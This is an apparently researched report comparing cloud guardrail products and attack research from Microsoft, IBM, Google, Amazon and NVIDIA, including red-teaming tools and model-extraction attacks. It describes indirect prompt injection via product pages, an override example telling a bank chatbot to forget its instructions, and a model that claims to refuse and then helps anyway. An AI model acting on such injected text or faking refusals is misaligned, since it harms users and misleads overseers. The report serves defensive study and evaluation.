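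The furniture retailer's chatbot reads product pages written by outside sellers, and a page might tell buyers to email the seller a photograph of any damage. That is a legitimate instruction for a human reader. If a classifier mistakes it for an attack, the chatbot may lose the page. With Spotlighting, the chatbot keeps the page, and the model should treat the sentence as information about the seller's policy. Hines and colleagues call it "accidental" injection when a model acts on instructions meant for people, and marking the source of the text seems a better remedy for that than looking for malice.

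A classifier can recognise an attack and record it, but if Spotlighting works, the model writes an ordinary summary and nobody learns that the page contained an attack. Both defences are probabilistic, so Microsoft uses them together and also deterministically blocks some of the harm a successful injection could do.

In user prompts, Prompt Shields looks for fake conversations, role-play, encoded text and attempts to change the system's rules. In documents, it looks for all of these and for commands that involve fraud, malware, stolen data or similar harms. Customers can choose whether the service blocks an attack or only reports it. By March 2025, the shield against direct attacks was on by default for Azure OpenAI models. Neither Microsoft's launch announcement nor its later announcement of the finished product gives a recall or false positive rate, so buyers have to rely on their own or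 independent tests.

### From advice to a switch

Prompt Shields reached general availability in August 2024, five months after the preview, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety*. The release did not include Spotlighting. One post announcing the release listed the paper among its resources. Another reused most of the March announcement but left out the passage on Spotlighting. Hines and colleagues presented their paper at a conference on machine learning for information security that October, when customers still had to build Spotlighting themselves.

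At its Build developer conference on May 19, 2025, Microsoft announced a preview of Spotlighting in Azure AI Content Safety, as an addition to Prompt Shields (Adesida, 2025, *Enterprise-grade controls for AI apps and agents built with Azure AI Foundry*). By mid-November, it had also announced a public preview in Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, citing figures from the 2024 paper. Those figures came from tests on models released in 2023 or earlier.

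In June 2026 Microsoft's documentation still listed Spotlighting as a preview, switched off by default. So the idea reached customers as advice in the month of the paper and as a switch 14 months later, and 13 months after that it was still not a finished service. (The names have changed more quickly. Azure AI Foundry is now Microsoft Foundry, and by August 2026 Microsoft had renamed Azure AI Content Safety "Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane".)

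The first step was probably fast largely because of who wrote the paper. Zarfati (2023), who co-wrote it, had announced the launch of Content Safety in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* ten months before the paper appeared. Mark Russinovich, whom the researchers thank for discussions, wrote a Microsoft post promoting Spotlighting soon after the launch. Because people from the product side were involved in the research, no product team had to discover the paper, judge it and persuade a manager to act on it. The same speed should not be expected for a method from a university.

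Having researchers inside the company isn't enough to get a method adopted. Some of the researchers who developed denoised smoothing also worked at Microsoft, and no provider is known to have adopted it. Spotlighting was far easier to adopt because it needed only a change to the prompt. Having researchers in-house also didn't obviously speed up the second step. Microsoft hasn't explained the 14 months, but encoding depends on a capable model, makes prompts longer and can have visible side effects, any of which would be a reason for caution. A managed version of datamarking was also less urgent because customers could write their own in an afternoon.

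Microsoft has published somewhat inconsistent figures for Spotlighting. In a Microsoft post, Russinovich reported that attack success fell from more than 20% to below the threshold of detection, while the paper reported a fall from over 50% to below 2%. A different model or task might explain this, since Hines and colleagues found that the starting rate varied a good deal with both, but Russinovich didn't describe the test in his post.

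### What the switch does

Microsoft's own descriptions of the feature conflict. Spotlighting, as described in the paper, alters text and does not detect anything. Adesida, however, presented it as improving the ability of Prompt Shields to "detect and handle" injections, and the Foundry post said that it would detect suspicious instructions and block unsafe content. The same post correctly explains that Spotlighting transforms content before it reaches the model, but its sample code sends a short document to the service and gets back the offending sentence, a "high" risk level and a reason for the warning. These are results a detector would return, since a tool that rewrites documents in base64 would have no such findings to report.

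The documentation is the better guide. Microsoft states there that the service transforms documents with base64 so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user and system prompts. Customers turn it on with `spotlighting_enabled`, in the settings for document attacks. A known side effect is that the model's responses occasionally mention that a document was in base64, even though nobody asked about encodings. This would be unlikely if the feature only scanned documents and reported on them, so the setting seems to apply the encoding mode from the paper, while the ordinary document shield detects attacks. The sample in the Foundry post may show an interface that Microsoft planned and later changed, or it may combine encoding and detection by mistake.

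The Azure feature offers only encoding, so customers who want datamarking still have to write it themselves. Hines and colleagues recommended encoding only for the most capable models, but Microsoft's documentation restricts the feature to models called through the Chat Completions API and sets no minimum capability. This probably matters less now because models have improved considerably since GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a company that uses a small, cheap model should still check that the model can read base64 reliably.

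Microsoft makes no direct charge for Spotlighting, but the customer pays for a longer prompt. Models charge by the token, a short piece of text. Take a document of 18,000 characters, which base64 turns into 24,000. English text averages roughly four characters per token, and base64 fewer, because it doesn't consist of familiar words. If it averages two, the number of extra tokens is

$$\frac{24{,}000}{2} - \frac{18{,}000}{4} = 12{,}000 - 4{,}500 = 7{,}500$$

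At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that adds about $0.0075 per document. Microsoft bills Prompt Shields separately through the Content Safety service, in records of up to 1,000 characters, with 5,000 records a month free. Turbo360, which sells software for managing Azure costs, gives the rate as $0.38 per 1,000 records, so scanning the same document would cost about $0.0068. On these assumptions, the free feature adds slightly more to the bill than Prompt Shields does. Both are cheap compared with the defences for classifiers. Microsoft also warns that encoding can push a large document over the model's input limit.

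The more serious restriction is that Spotlighting was available for models but not for agents as of June 2026, according to Microsoft's overview of guardrails. If a developer adds it to a guardrail and assigns the guardrail to an agent, it has no effect there. Yet the Foundry announcement had told developers to use Spotlighting to protect their agents, as did a later Microsoft community post. Indirect injection is also most dangerous in agents. If the furniture retailer had built its chatbot with Foundry's agent service, Spotlighting would not have marked the hidden instruction on the product page before it reached the model. The document shield could still have caught the instruction if the retailer had set it to scan what the chatbot's tools return.

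### How alerts reach the security team

When Prompt Shields detects an attack, the response to the application records the detection and whether the request was blocked. A small developer may see nothing else. Larger companies usually have security staff who watch for attacks on all their systems, and many of these staff use Microsoft Defender, a family of security products.

Microsoft sends alerts from Prompt Shields to Defender for Cloud, which monitors a customer's cloud services, and from there to the Defender XDR portal, where security staff can compare them with alerts from elsewhere. An injection in a shared document looks more like part of a break-in if the portal also shows a suspicious login to the account that uploaded the document. This gives staff a reason to investigate, though it doesn't make the Prompt Shields classifier more accurate.

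At Build 2025, Microsoft also began showing Defender's alerts inside Foundry, so that developers could see them without waiting for the security team. That October, Nakibly (2025) described a similar connection between Defender and Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Defender's protection for agents built in Foundry entered public preview on February 2, 2026. Defender could then monitor these agents for attacks, but Spotlighting, which is meant to make those attacks less likely to succeed, still did not work for them.

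## How do IBM, Google and Amazon build guardrails from research?

IBM, Google and Amazon have published very different amounts of research on their guardrails. IBM's researchers have described their guard models in detail, including how they found the people who labelled the training data. Google cites no research for its service, Model Armor. Amazon's researchers have published a long paper on one part of Bedrock Guardrails, but that part doesn't deal with attackers.

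### Granite Guardian

Granite Guardian is IBM's family of guard models, which are language models used to judge text rather than write it. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) introduced versions with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, in the paper *Granite Guardian*. They all worked at IBM Research, and several, including Ambrish Rawat, had also worked on ART.

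An application gives the guard model some text, a definition of one risk and an instruction to decide whether that risk is present. The model answers yes or no, and the probability it gives to each answer serves as a confidence score. Because the definition is part of the prompt, customers can also write their own. The furniture retailer could ask the model to flag any reply that promises a delivery date. IBM trained the model on ten risks:

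| Risk | Checked in the user's prompt | Checked in the model's response |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in general, social bias, profanity, sexual content, unethical behaviour, violence | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreaking | Yes | No |
| Retrieved documents that don't bear on the question | Yes | No |
| Claims that the documents don't support | No | Yes |
| Replies that don't answer the question | No | Yes |

Jailbreaking is the only item on the list that necessarily involves an attack, and the list doesn't include indirect prompt injection. A customer could write a definition for indirect prompt injection, but the training data that Padhi and colleagues describe doesn't cover it.

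People labelled some of the training data. IBM took 7,000 opening messages from a public Anthropic dataset, had three language models write the responses, and paid a labelling company, DataForce, to have three people judge each pair independently. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the labellers' agreement about jailbreaking in prompts was 0.725, compared with at least 0.817 for every other category of prompt. This makes sense, because recognising a jailbreak requires judging what the writer is trying to do, which is harder than spotting profanity. The labels were therefore least reliable for the only category that involves an adversary. In a later round, IBM used an early version of the guard model to classify new examples, and sent people the 1,000 that it classified with the least confidence.

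The rest of the data was synthetic. Language models wrote harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to smash a tennis ball, to train the guard not to raise false alarms. They also wrote harmful prompts and disguised them using 24 strategies that IBM had collected from earlier research. The researchers also ran automated attacks, some of them extensions of published algorithms, against Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, and IBM's Granite models. They added the resulting jailbreaks to the training set.

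IBM used published attacks to train a product. The method resembles adversarial training, except that IBM attacked chat models rather than the guard it was training. The guard therefore learned what attacks on chatbots look like, but had much less training against attackers who adapt their methods to fool the guard itself.

Guard models also have to be fast, because users wait for the check as well as the answer. The layers of a neural network run one after another, so IBM removed layers that contributed little, cutting the model from 8 billion parameters to 5 billion. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, the smaller model runs 1.4 times as fast with no loss of accuracy. If running time were proportional to size, it would run 1.6 times as fast, so IBM achieved most of the possible saving. The smaller model can also flag harmful remarks in multi-turn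 conversations and provide a confidence level.

Customers can use Granite Guardian through watsonx, IBM's AI platform, or download it free under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows them to build it into products they sell. Those who run it themselves pay only for the hardware. IBM Research doesn't mention a separate price for the hosted version. A guard model is much easier to offer as a service than ART, because it returns an answer as soon as someone sends it text, while ART left customers to write their own code.

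### OneShield

A different group at IBM Research built OneShield, which combines many small detectors. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an orchestrator that sends each prompt or response to all the detectors at once. Some detectors assign the text to a category such as health advice or self-harm. Others pick out personal information, or compare the text with a collection of documents to find copied passages and factual errors. The detector for hateful and abusive language is a small Granite Guardian model.

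A policy manager, separate from the detectors, collects all their results and can let the text through, mask part of it or block it. This allows rules that no single detector could apply. For example, a company might allow people's names and mildly rude language, but block any sentence that combines a name with hate. Keeping the policy separate also lets a company use different policies for Europe and California without retraining anything.

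The detectors run in parallel, so the total delay is only as long as the slowest one takes. DeLuca and colleagues report an average delay of 0.521 milliseconds for short prompts. That seems too fast for a system in which some detectors are neural networks that can run on ordinary processors, so they may have meant seconds.

IBM has used OneShield internally since late 2023, typically for thousands of requests a day. Its best-documented public use was in InstructLab, an open-source project from IBM and Red Hat in which anyone can submit examples for training language models. OneShield checked more than 1,200 submissions and held back any that seemed to break the project's code of conduct until one of about ten reviewers had looked at them. The reviewers confirmed potential violations in about 100 submissions (8.25%).

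The self-harm detector shows how much precision can fall outside the laboratory. On a test set with many real cases, its precision was 96% and its false positive rate 2%. On one part of the InstructLab submissions, the false positive rate was much better, at 0.24%, and the detector missed nothing, yet its precision was only 37.5%. These figures fit together if about one text in 700 was a real case:

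$$\frac{0.00144 \times 1}{0.00144 \times 1 + 0.99856 \times 0.0024} \approx 37.5\%$$

The numerator is the share of texts that are real cases, all of which the detector caught. The denominator is that share plus the share of texts that were harmless but flagged by mistake. More than six in ten alarms were false. Ten people can sort out a handful of false alarms, but a live chatbot has to act on each alarm immediately.

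OneShield is less relevant to attacks than its name suggests, because DeLuca and colleagues list no detector for jailbreaks or prompt injection. They describe a system that IBM runs internally rather than sells, so IBM's customers benefit mostly indirectly, for example when IBM uses it to keep confidential client data out of a model's training set.

### Free parts from Meta and NVIDIA

Companies that don't want to train a guard model can start with a free one, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which labels conversations safe or unsafe. Llama Guard is a language model, so its accuracy depends on how well it has learned the categories of harm. DeLuca and colleagues say it also reduces prompt injections, but Padhi and colleagues report that Meta uses a separate model, Prompt Guard, for jailbreaks and injections. A company that installs only Llama Guard therefore still needs a tool for detecting these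 attacks.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for controlling a conversation. A developer writes examples of what users might say and rules for what should happen next. When a message arrives, the software turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the stored examples with the most similar numbers and applies their rule. A furniture retailer could use this to steer questions about politics back to furniture. DeLuca and colleagues, describing a competitor, object that the rules need constant updating and can make conversations stilted. A message unlike any of the examples may also match the wrong rule.

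A toolkit controls when a check runs and what happens with the result, while a guard model does the checking. A vendor can combine the two, add a dashboard and support, and sell a product without labelling any data. Cloud providers can also rent out the guard model on its own. *Amazon Bedrock*, a price list from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes the guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released openly. The smaller version costs $0.07 per million input tokens in the US.

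Releasing a guard freely makes it easier to attack, because anyone can download it and become a white-box attacker without having to extract a copy through queries. But it also lets independent researchers test the guard thoroughly and publish its failures, whereas buyers of a closed guard mostly have to trust the seller. Openness seems the better choice if the company that builds the product keeps updating the guard, and the worse one if it installs a single version and never updates it.

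### Model Armor

Google's Model Armor screens prompts, responses and documents for jailbreaks, prompt injection, harmful content, sensitive data and malicious links. Google Cloud says it works with any model on any cloud. Customers choose which filters to use and the confidence level required to flag content. The "high" setting flags only near-certain violations, while "low and above" flags anything slightly suspicious.

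Google seems to expect customers to complain more about false positives than about missed attacks. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* suggests that the most sensitive setting may suit prompt injection, where a missed attack can be very damaging. But it recommends the medium setting for a first deployment, and "high", the least sensitive, for applications like Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for workplaces, to avoid false positives. The least sensitive setting may be right even for an assistant exposed to indirect injection, since employees would soon abandon one that kept refusing to open their files. The documentation gives no recall or false positive rate for any setting, so customers can't tell how many attacks this one would miss.

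Google's Model Armor filter has an "inspect only" mode, which records what it would have blocked but lets everything through. Google recommends starting in this mode with a set of known good and bad examples, then switching to blocking after studying the logs. This is sound practice, but customers have to measure the filter's performance themselves because Google doesn't provide a measurement.

The documentation cites no research paper either. According to Google Cloud's product page, *Model Armor*, the service combines fixed rules, machine learning models and reasoning models. A Google Cloud summary for executives lists some of the older Google technologies behind it, including one that detects dangerous websites, one for unsafe content and one that prevents data leaks. The filters for links, harmful content and sensitive data probably came from these technologies, but they don't explain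 how Google built the detector for jailbreaks and injections.

Google publishes research in this area, including work on training its Gemini models to resist prompt injection. It also released ShieldGemma, an open model that detects harassment, hate speech, violence and similar content. Model Armor may well draw on some of this work, but Google doesn't mention a connection in its descriptions of the product.

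Model Armor checks each prompt and response separately, without the conversation history, and it doesn't decode encoded text. An application that also uses the encoding mode of Microsoft's Spotlighting therefore has to send a document to Model Armor before encoding it.

### Amazon's filter for prompt attacks

Bedrock is Amazon's service for hosting language models, and Bedrock Guardrails is the set of checks that customers can add to them. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025), customers can also apply these checks to models hosted elsewhere. One of the checks is a filter for prompt attacks.

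AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines three kinds of prompt attack: jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to make the model reveal its system prompt. It describes all three as things that users type. In its example of injection, a bank's customer tells the chatbot to forget its instructions and explain how to bake a pizza. This differs from indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are in material the model reads, such as a web page. Buyers who compare feature lists could easily miss the difference, because all the lists use the word "injection".

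The filter also depends on how the customer's developers write the prompt. The retailer's own instructions to its chatbot ("You are a helpful assistant for furniture buyers") can look much like an attacker's attempt to give it a new role. To avoid blocking its customers' system prompts, Amazon asks developers to put tags around the user's input, and the filter examines only the tagged text. If the retailer tagged only the buyer's message, the filter would skip the product page. With two common ways of calling a model, the filter detects no prompt attacks if the tags are missing.

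AWS has since made it easier to check one piece of text at a time. On June 16, 2026, it released an interface for agents, which may take dozens of steps to answer one request (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*, 2026). The developer sends any text at any step, names the checks to run and gets back a score. The retailer could check the product page as soon as its code fetches it. The interface never blocks anything, so the retailer's code has to decide which scores are too high and how to respond to them.

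AWS cites no research behind its prompt-attack filter and doesn't appear to have published any. Its documentation explains how to set the filter's strength to low, medium or high, but gives no recall or false positive rate for these settings.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Automated Reasoning checks, another part of Bedrock Guardrails, have a much better research record. They test whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, nearly all at Amazon Web Services (AWS), explained the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025). The product came before the paper. AWS announced a preview in December 2024 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), promising "a verifiable proof" that an answer is accurate. It announced general availability in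 August 2025 in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and the paper followed that November.

The customer first uploads a policy document. Language models translate it into logical rules, which the company's experts can inspect and correct. Later, when the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the same logic. By default, the check goes ahead only if all three translations agree. A solver, an ordinary program that works out the consequences of logical statements, then tests whether

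$$M \wedge P \models C$$

Here $M$ is the set of rules, $P$ the facts of the user's case and $C$ the chatbot's claim. The formula means that whenever the rules and facts are true, the claim must also be true.

An and colleagues use the example of a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half of the resulting fee with credits, which cost $0.60 for each dollar they cover and come in multiples of five, but anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. The park then adds 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot says no. Without credits, it is right:

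$$(37.50 \times 0.60 + 10) \times 1.10 = 35.75$$

But if she buys $15 of credits for $9, she gives up part of her discount and still pays less:

$$(37.50 \times 0.75 + 10 - 15 + 9) \times 1.10 \approx 35.34$$

Two Claude models released in 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer. The solver found this second case and reported that the answer doesn't follow from the rules.

The solver's logic is exact, but language models do the translating, and they can make mistakes. An and colleagues therefore tested the whole system, and reported 99.4% "soundness" on one test of 1,689 answers:

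| | Check approved the answer | Check did not approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows from the rules | 169 | 962 |
| Answer does not follow | 10 | 548 |

The researchers define soundness as one minus the share of all answers that the check wrongly approves, which is 1 − 10/1,689. This measure is generous, since a check that never approved anything would score 100%. A company that shows customers only approved answers will care more that 10 of the 179 approved answers, or 5.6%, were wrong. The check also approved only 14.9% of the answers that did follow. When the researchers asked one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge the same answers, 8% of its approvals were wrong, but it approved 35.4% of the answers that did follow. The logical check's approvals were somewhat more reliable but much rarer, which could be a good trade for a bank that can send the remaining questions to its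 staff.

None of this protects against attackers. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists "No prompt injection protection" first among the limitations and tells customers to use the content filters for that. If the hidden instruction made the retailer's chatbot leak an address while correctly explaining the refund policy, the check could approve the explanation and miss the leak. The check can also miss an honest mistake if the rules don't cover it. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note, and the check may approve the claim if the policy has no way to record that a note is fake. The checks work only in English and, like the new interface for agents, report problems without blocking anything.

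Amazon's policy checker is backed by published research but is designed on the assumption that nobody is attacking it, while no published research accompanies its attack filter. This may be because a detailed account of an attack filter could help people get around it, whereas a paper about policy checking reveals little. IBM published a detailed account of an attack filter anyway, so the technology doesn't force providers to keep such details secret.

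### What the checks cost

Amazon cut the price of its content filters, which include the prompt-attack filter, by 80% in December 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024). In August 2026, they still cost $0.15 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each. Through the new interface, customers can buy the prompt-attack check alone for $0.08 and the other content filters for $0.07. Automated Reasoning checks cost $0.17 per 1,000 text units for each policy. Google charges $0.10 per million tokens after the first 2 million each month, and counts about four characters as one token.

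| Service | Price of checking a million characters |
|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shields | $0.38 |
| Bedrock content filters, including prompt attacks | $0.15 |
| Bedrock prompt-attack check alone | $0.08 |
| Model Armor | $0.025 |

These prices assume long texts. Amazon bills a 200-character message as a full text unit, so if the million characters arrive as 5,000 such messages, its prompt-attack check costs $0.40. Google's price stays at $0.025, a sixteenth as much.

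How much these charges add to the total cost depends mostly on the model behind the guardrail. In August 2026, Amazon charged $5.50 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $1.38 per million characters, so the prompt-attack check would add only about 6% to the cost of processing a long document. GPT-5.6 Luna cost $0.22 per million input tokens, or about $0.055 per million characters, which is less than the price of the check itself.

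## How does attack research reach customers?

Attack research reaches customers in two ways. Companies package known attacks as tests that customers run on their own AI systems, and providers repair their services after researchers report new flaws. Customers who find a problem through testing still have to fix it themselves, while a repair to a cloud service can protect all its customers at once, usually without their noticing.

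### IBM's robustness score

IBM offers such a test in watsonx.governance, its software for evaluating and monitoring AI systems. The test scores the "adversarial robustness" of a prompt template, the fixed text of a prompt with gaps, called variables, for parts that change, such as a user's question. The software fills the gaps with attacks, sends the prompts to the model and uses the replies to calculate a score between 0 and 1, where higher is better. IBM was promoting checks of this kind by September 2024, when *Securing your prompts from Adversarial Attacks using IBM watsonx.governance* (Gade, 2024) described how the software detects prompt injection and leaks of the template.

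IBM sorts the attacks into three categories. Basic attacks are direct requests for unwanted output, and they work on models that have had no training against attacks. Intermediate attacks use ordinary language to prepare the model to follow the attacker's instructions. Advanced attacks require knowledge of how the model encodes text or access to internal resources.

The software searches each reply for phrases that models typically use when they refuse, and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It doesn't judge whether the reply is harmful. Suppose someone asks the furniture retailer's chatbot to write malware, and it replies, "I can help with orders and returns. Do you have an order number?" The attacker got no malware, and a good shop assistant might have given the same answer, but the reply lowers the score because it contains none of those phrases. IBM acknowledges that its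 method can miss safe replies that ask a clarifying question, explain what is wrong with the request or change the subject.

Counting only outright refusals can greatly understate how many attacks the chatbot resists. If it refuses 40 of 50 attacks, deflects eight and obeys two, it scores 0.80, although it resisted 96%. The retailer could raise the score to 0.96 without making the chatbot any safer by telling it to say "I can't help with that" instead of changing the subject.

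IBM describes the score as a lower bound on the model's true robustness. This holds only if every reply that contains a refusal phrase is a real refusal. A model that apologises, says it can't help and then helps anyway would presumably pass. Still, a phrase list takes almost no compute to run, and it always classifies the same reply the same way.

The sample may also be small, since IBM requires only 50 model calls for each variable. If the model refuses 47 of 50 attacks, the score is 0.94, but another 50 attacks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different result. The Wilson formula, a standard method for proportions, gives a 95% interval of

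$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.978 \pm 0.076}{1.077} \approx 0.84 \text{ to } 0.98$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the score of 0.94, $n$ is the 50 attacks, and $z$ is 1.96, the number of standard deviations on either side of the average that covers 95% of a bell curve. In the long run, attacks like these might succeed anywhere from one time in fifty to one time in six. If the retailer edits its template and the score drops from 0.94 to 0.88, the model refused three fewer attacks, which could easily be chance.

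With 500 calls and the same refusal rate, the interval would narrow to between 0.92 and 0.96. At 1,500 tokens per call and an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, 500 calls cost $0.75, so stopping at the minimum saves little money.

The interval applies only to attacks from the same collection, however many calls the test makes. It doesn't cover a new attack or one written for this particular template. IBM notes that the attacks and the list of phrases need periodic updates. The metric also supports only English, so a retailer with Spanish-speaking customers would learn little about attacks in Spanish.

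Customers need a paid plan and some programming skill to use the metric, because IBM offers it only through its Python software, according to IBM's *Metrics computation with the Python SDK*. If the score is low, customers have to make the fixes themselves, and IBM suggests choosing a model with better safety training, tightening the template's instructions or adding guardrails. IBM's separate *Jailbreak Metric* uses Granite Guardian instead of a phrase list, but it checks whether a prompt is an attempted jailbreak, so it can't show whether the attempt worked.

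### PyRIT and Microsoft's managed version

Microsoft's AI Red Team first wrote PyRIT as a set of one-off scripts. The team's earlier tool, Counterfit, lacked attacks for generative models. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2024 the team had used the tool in more than 100 operations, including tests of Copilot products and Microsoft's Phi-3 models.

PyRIT consists of parts that a tester can combine to supply attack prompts, rewrite them, send them to the target and judge the replies. The judge can be a fixed rule, a classifier or a language model, so users who don't want to rely on phrase lists can use a model instead. PyRIT can also carry on a conversation, with a language model revising the attack after each reply. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried this on Gandalf, a public game from the security company Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to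 reveal a password. PyRIT obtained the passwords for the first four of ten levels.

Published attacks can reach PyRIT's users quickly. Lopez Munoz and colleagues list eight attack methods that users can run by choosing a target and a few settings, and Microsoft worked with Stanford to add two of them. Automation also makes it easier to repeat a prompt, which is useful because a model may refuse it once and comply the next time. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's researchers explain that testing at scale lets them estimate how likely a failure is. They also acknowledge that a more powerful tool can do more harm as well as more good.

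PyRIT is free, but its users have to assemble the tests themselves. According to *Securing Your AI Agents Before They Ship* (vsriramdas, 2026), a post on Microsoft's community site, it provides "the building blocks, not the pipeline". Microsoft supplies much of that pipeline in its AI Red Teaming Agent, which entered public preview in Azure AI Foundry on April 4, 2025. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) describes it as a combination of PyRIT's attacks, a language model trained to write attacks, and an automatic judge. Customers pay for the judging at Azure's usual rates for safety evaluations. Since PyRIT's attacks are free, they are mainly paying for convenience and an assessment of the results.

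The tool originally tested for four kinds of harmful content: hateful, sexual, violent and related to self-harm. Microsoft supplies up to 100 attack objectives for each, so a full scan can cover 400, compared with IBM's minimum of 50 calls per variable. A language model judges the replies, so a polite deflection should pass. But the judge can make mistakes, and in Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent* the company warns of false positives and recommends reviewing results before acting on them. Suppose that eight of 400 attacks really succeed, and that the judge catches all eight but also wrongly flags 3% of the other 392 replies. The reported attack success rate is then

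$$\frac{8 + 0.03 \times 392}{400} \approx 5\%$$

That is more than double the true rate of 2%.

In November 2025, Microsoft extended the tool to risks specific to agents, such as leaks of sensitive data and forbidden actions (Microsoft, 2025). The software drafts a list of forbidden actions from a description of the agent and its tools, and the customer corrects and approves it. The software then writes attacks to provoke those actions. The retailer could put "sending a customer's address to an outside website" on the list and test whether hidden instructions in a product page cause it. But it would have to run the chatbot in Microsoft's Foundry, because these tests only work on models and agents there (Microsoft, *Run AI Red Teaming Agent in the cloud*). The tests also use mock tools and synthetic data, so a good result doesn't prove that the chatbot is safe with real tools and data.

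Customers can schedule the tests to repeat after launch. Microsoft made Foundry's general evaluation features generally available in March 2026 (*Foundry Agent Service is GA*, 2026). But in June, Microsoft's documentation still listed the red teaming tool as a preview that was not recommended for production workloads.

Microsoft has also made PyRIT easier for ordinary software engineers to use. In May 2026 it released RAMPART, a free tool for writing attacks as standard software tests while building an agent, according to Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Open Sources AI Safety Tools for Agent Development* (2026). An engineer who changes the retailer's chatbot could then rerun an old attack as routinely as she tests the refund button.

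### garak and agent testing at IBM

NVIDIA's garak puts each attack on a language model in a standard form, called a probe, that people without much expertise can run on almost any chatbot. It sends messages to the chatbot and examines the responses, much as a network scanner does with the machines on a network. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) explains that security staff could already test image models with ART, but for language models they depended on researchers to publish their code, which often needed substantial changes before it would run on another model.

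Some of garak's judges are also phrase lists, but they look for signs that an attack worked, while IBM's list looks for signs that it failed. An unfamiliar refusal therefore lowers IBM's score, whereas garak can miss an unfamiliar success and make a model look safer than it is. Derczynski and colleagues concede that such lists catch only known problems, and they use trained classifiers to judge some other kinds of output. They designed garak more to discover weaknesses than to rank models. This seems the right use for it, since a weakness is worth knowing about even if the test missed others.

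NVIDIA built its NeMo Auditor product on garak. NVIDIA's *Vulnerability Scanning* describes it as an early-access release with limited support. Using it in production requires a licence for NVIDIA AI Enterprise, the company's paid software suite, according to NVIDIA's *NeMo Auditor*. Start-ups such as Promptfoo have developed similar tests.

IBM has a separate test for agents in watsonx Orchestrate, its platform for building and running them. IBM divides the attacks into those based on the agent's own instructions and generic ones. The distinction is useful because an agent might resist every generic attack but fail against one that exploits its refund rules. The customer creates a set of example conversations, and the software uses them to plan attacks and reports how often the attacks succeed. The test works only with Orchestrate's native agents. If the retailer had built and hosted its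 chatbot elsewhere, it could test the chatbot with PyRIT or garak, but not with IBM's or Microsoft's agent test.

### Copying models through their answers

Packaged tests mostly rely on attacks that are already public. When researchers find a new attack on a commercial service, they usually tell the provider before publishing it.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that people could copy models on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services just by requesting predictions. They attacked models they had trained in their own accounts, to avoid stealing from anyone. The four copies they reported took between 650 and 4,013 queries and at most 35 minutes each, and matched the originals on every input they tested. At BigML's minimum charge for querying another customer's model, 4,013 queries would have cost between $0.40 and $20, depending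 on the subscription. A single customer could therefore have copied the model that a business relied on to sell predictions.

The services made this easy by returning a detailed confidence value with each answer. Amazon's values had 16 significant digits. For a simple model, each value gives the attacker an equation in the model's unknown internal numbers. Once the attacker has as many equations as unknowns, they can solve for all the numbers.

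Removing the confidence values would have hurt customers who need them. A bank, for example, might approve a loan automatically at 99% confidence and send it to an employee at 55%. Removing them also wouldn't have stopped the copying, because Tramèr and colleagues could make close copies from the labels alone, using up to 100 times as many queries. Rounding the values to two or three decimal places weakened some attacks, but rounding to five, as BigML already did, had no effect on them. The researchers notified the affected services in February 2016. Neither Amazon nor BigML is known to have changed its service as a result.

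Providers did respond to a later attack of this kind. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered information that developers had kept secret about their commercial language models. Such a model computes internally with lists of perhaps a few thousand numbers. Its last layer turns each list into a much longer one, with a score for every token the model can produce. The length of the internal list, called the model's width, roughly indicates the model's size.

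If the model's width is 2,048, at least one of any 2,049 lists of scores is a combination of the others, however many scores each list contains. Someone who collects enough lists can therefore work out the width and also reconstruct the last layer in a mathematically equivalent form.

OpenAI and Google didn't show customers the full lists of token probabilities, but customers could work them out by combining two options in the services. One showed the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the other let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two small models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also measured the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the measurements were correct and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated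 that extracting the last layers of those versions would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try.

The attack exposed only a small part of the models. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a stolen last layer and no obvious way to extract the earlier layers. But nobody had previously extracted such precise information from a deployed language model of this type, and the attack used only features available to paying customers.

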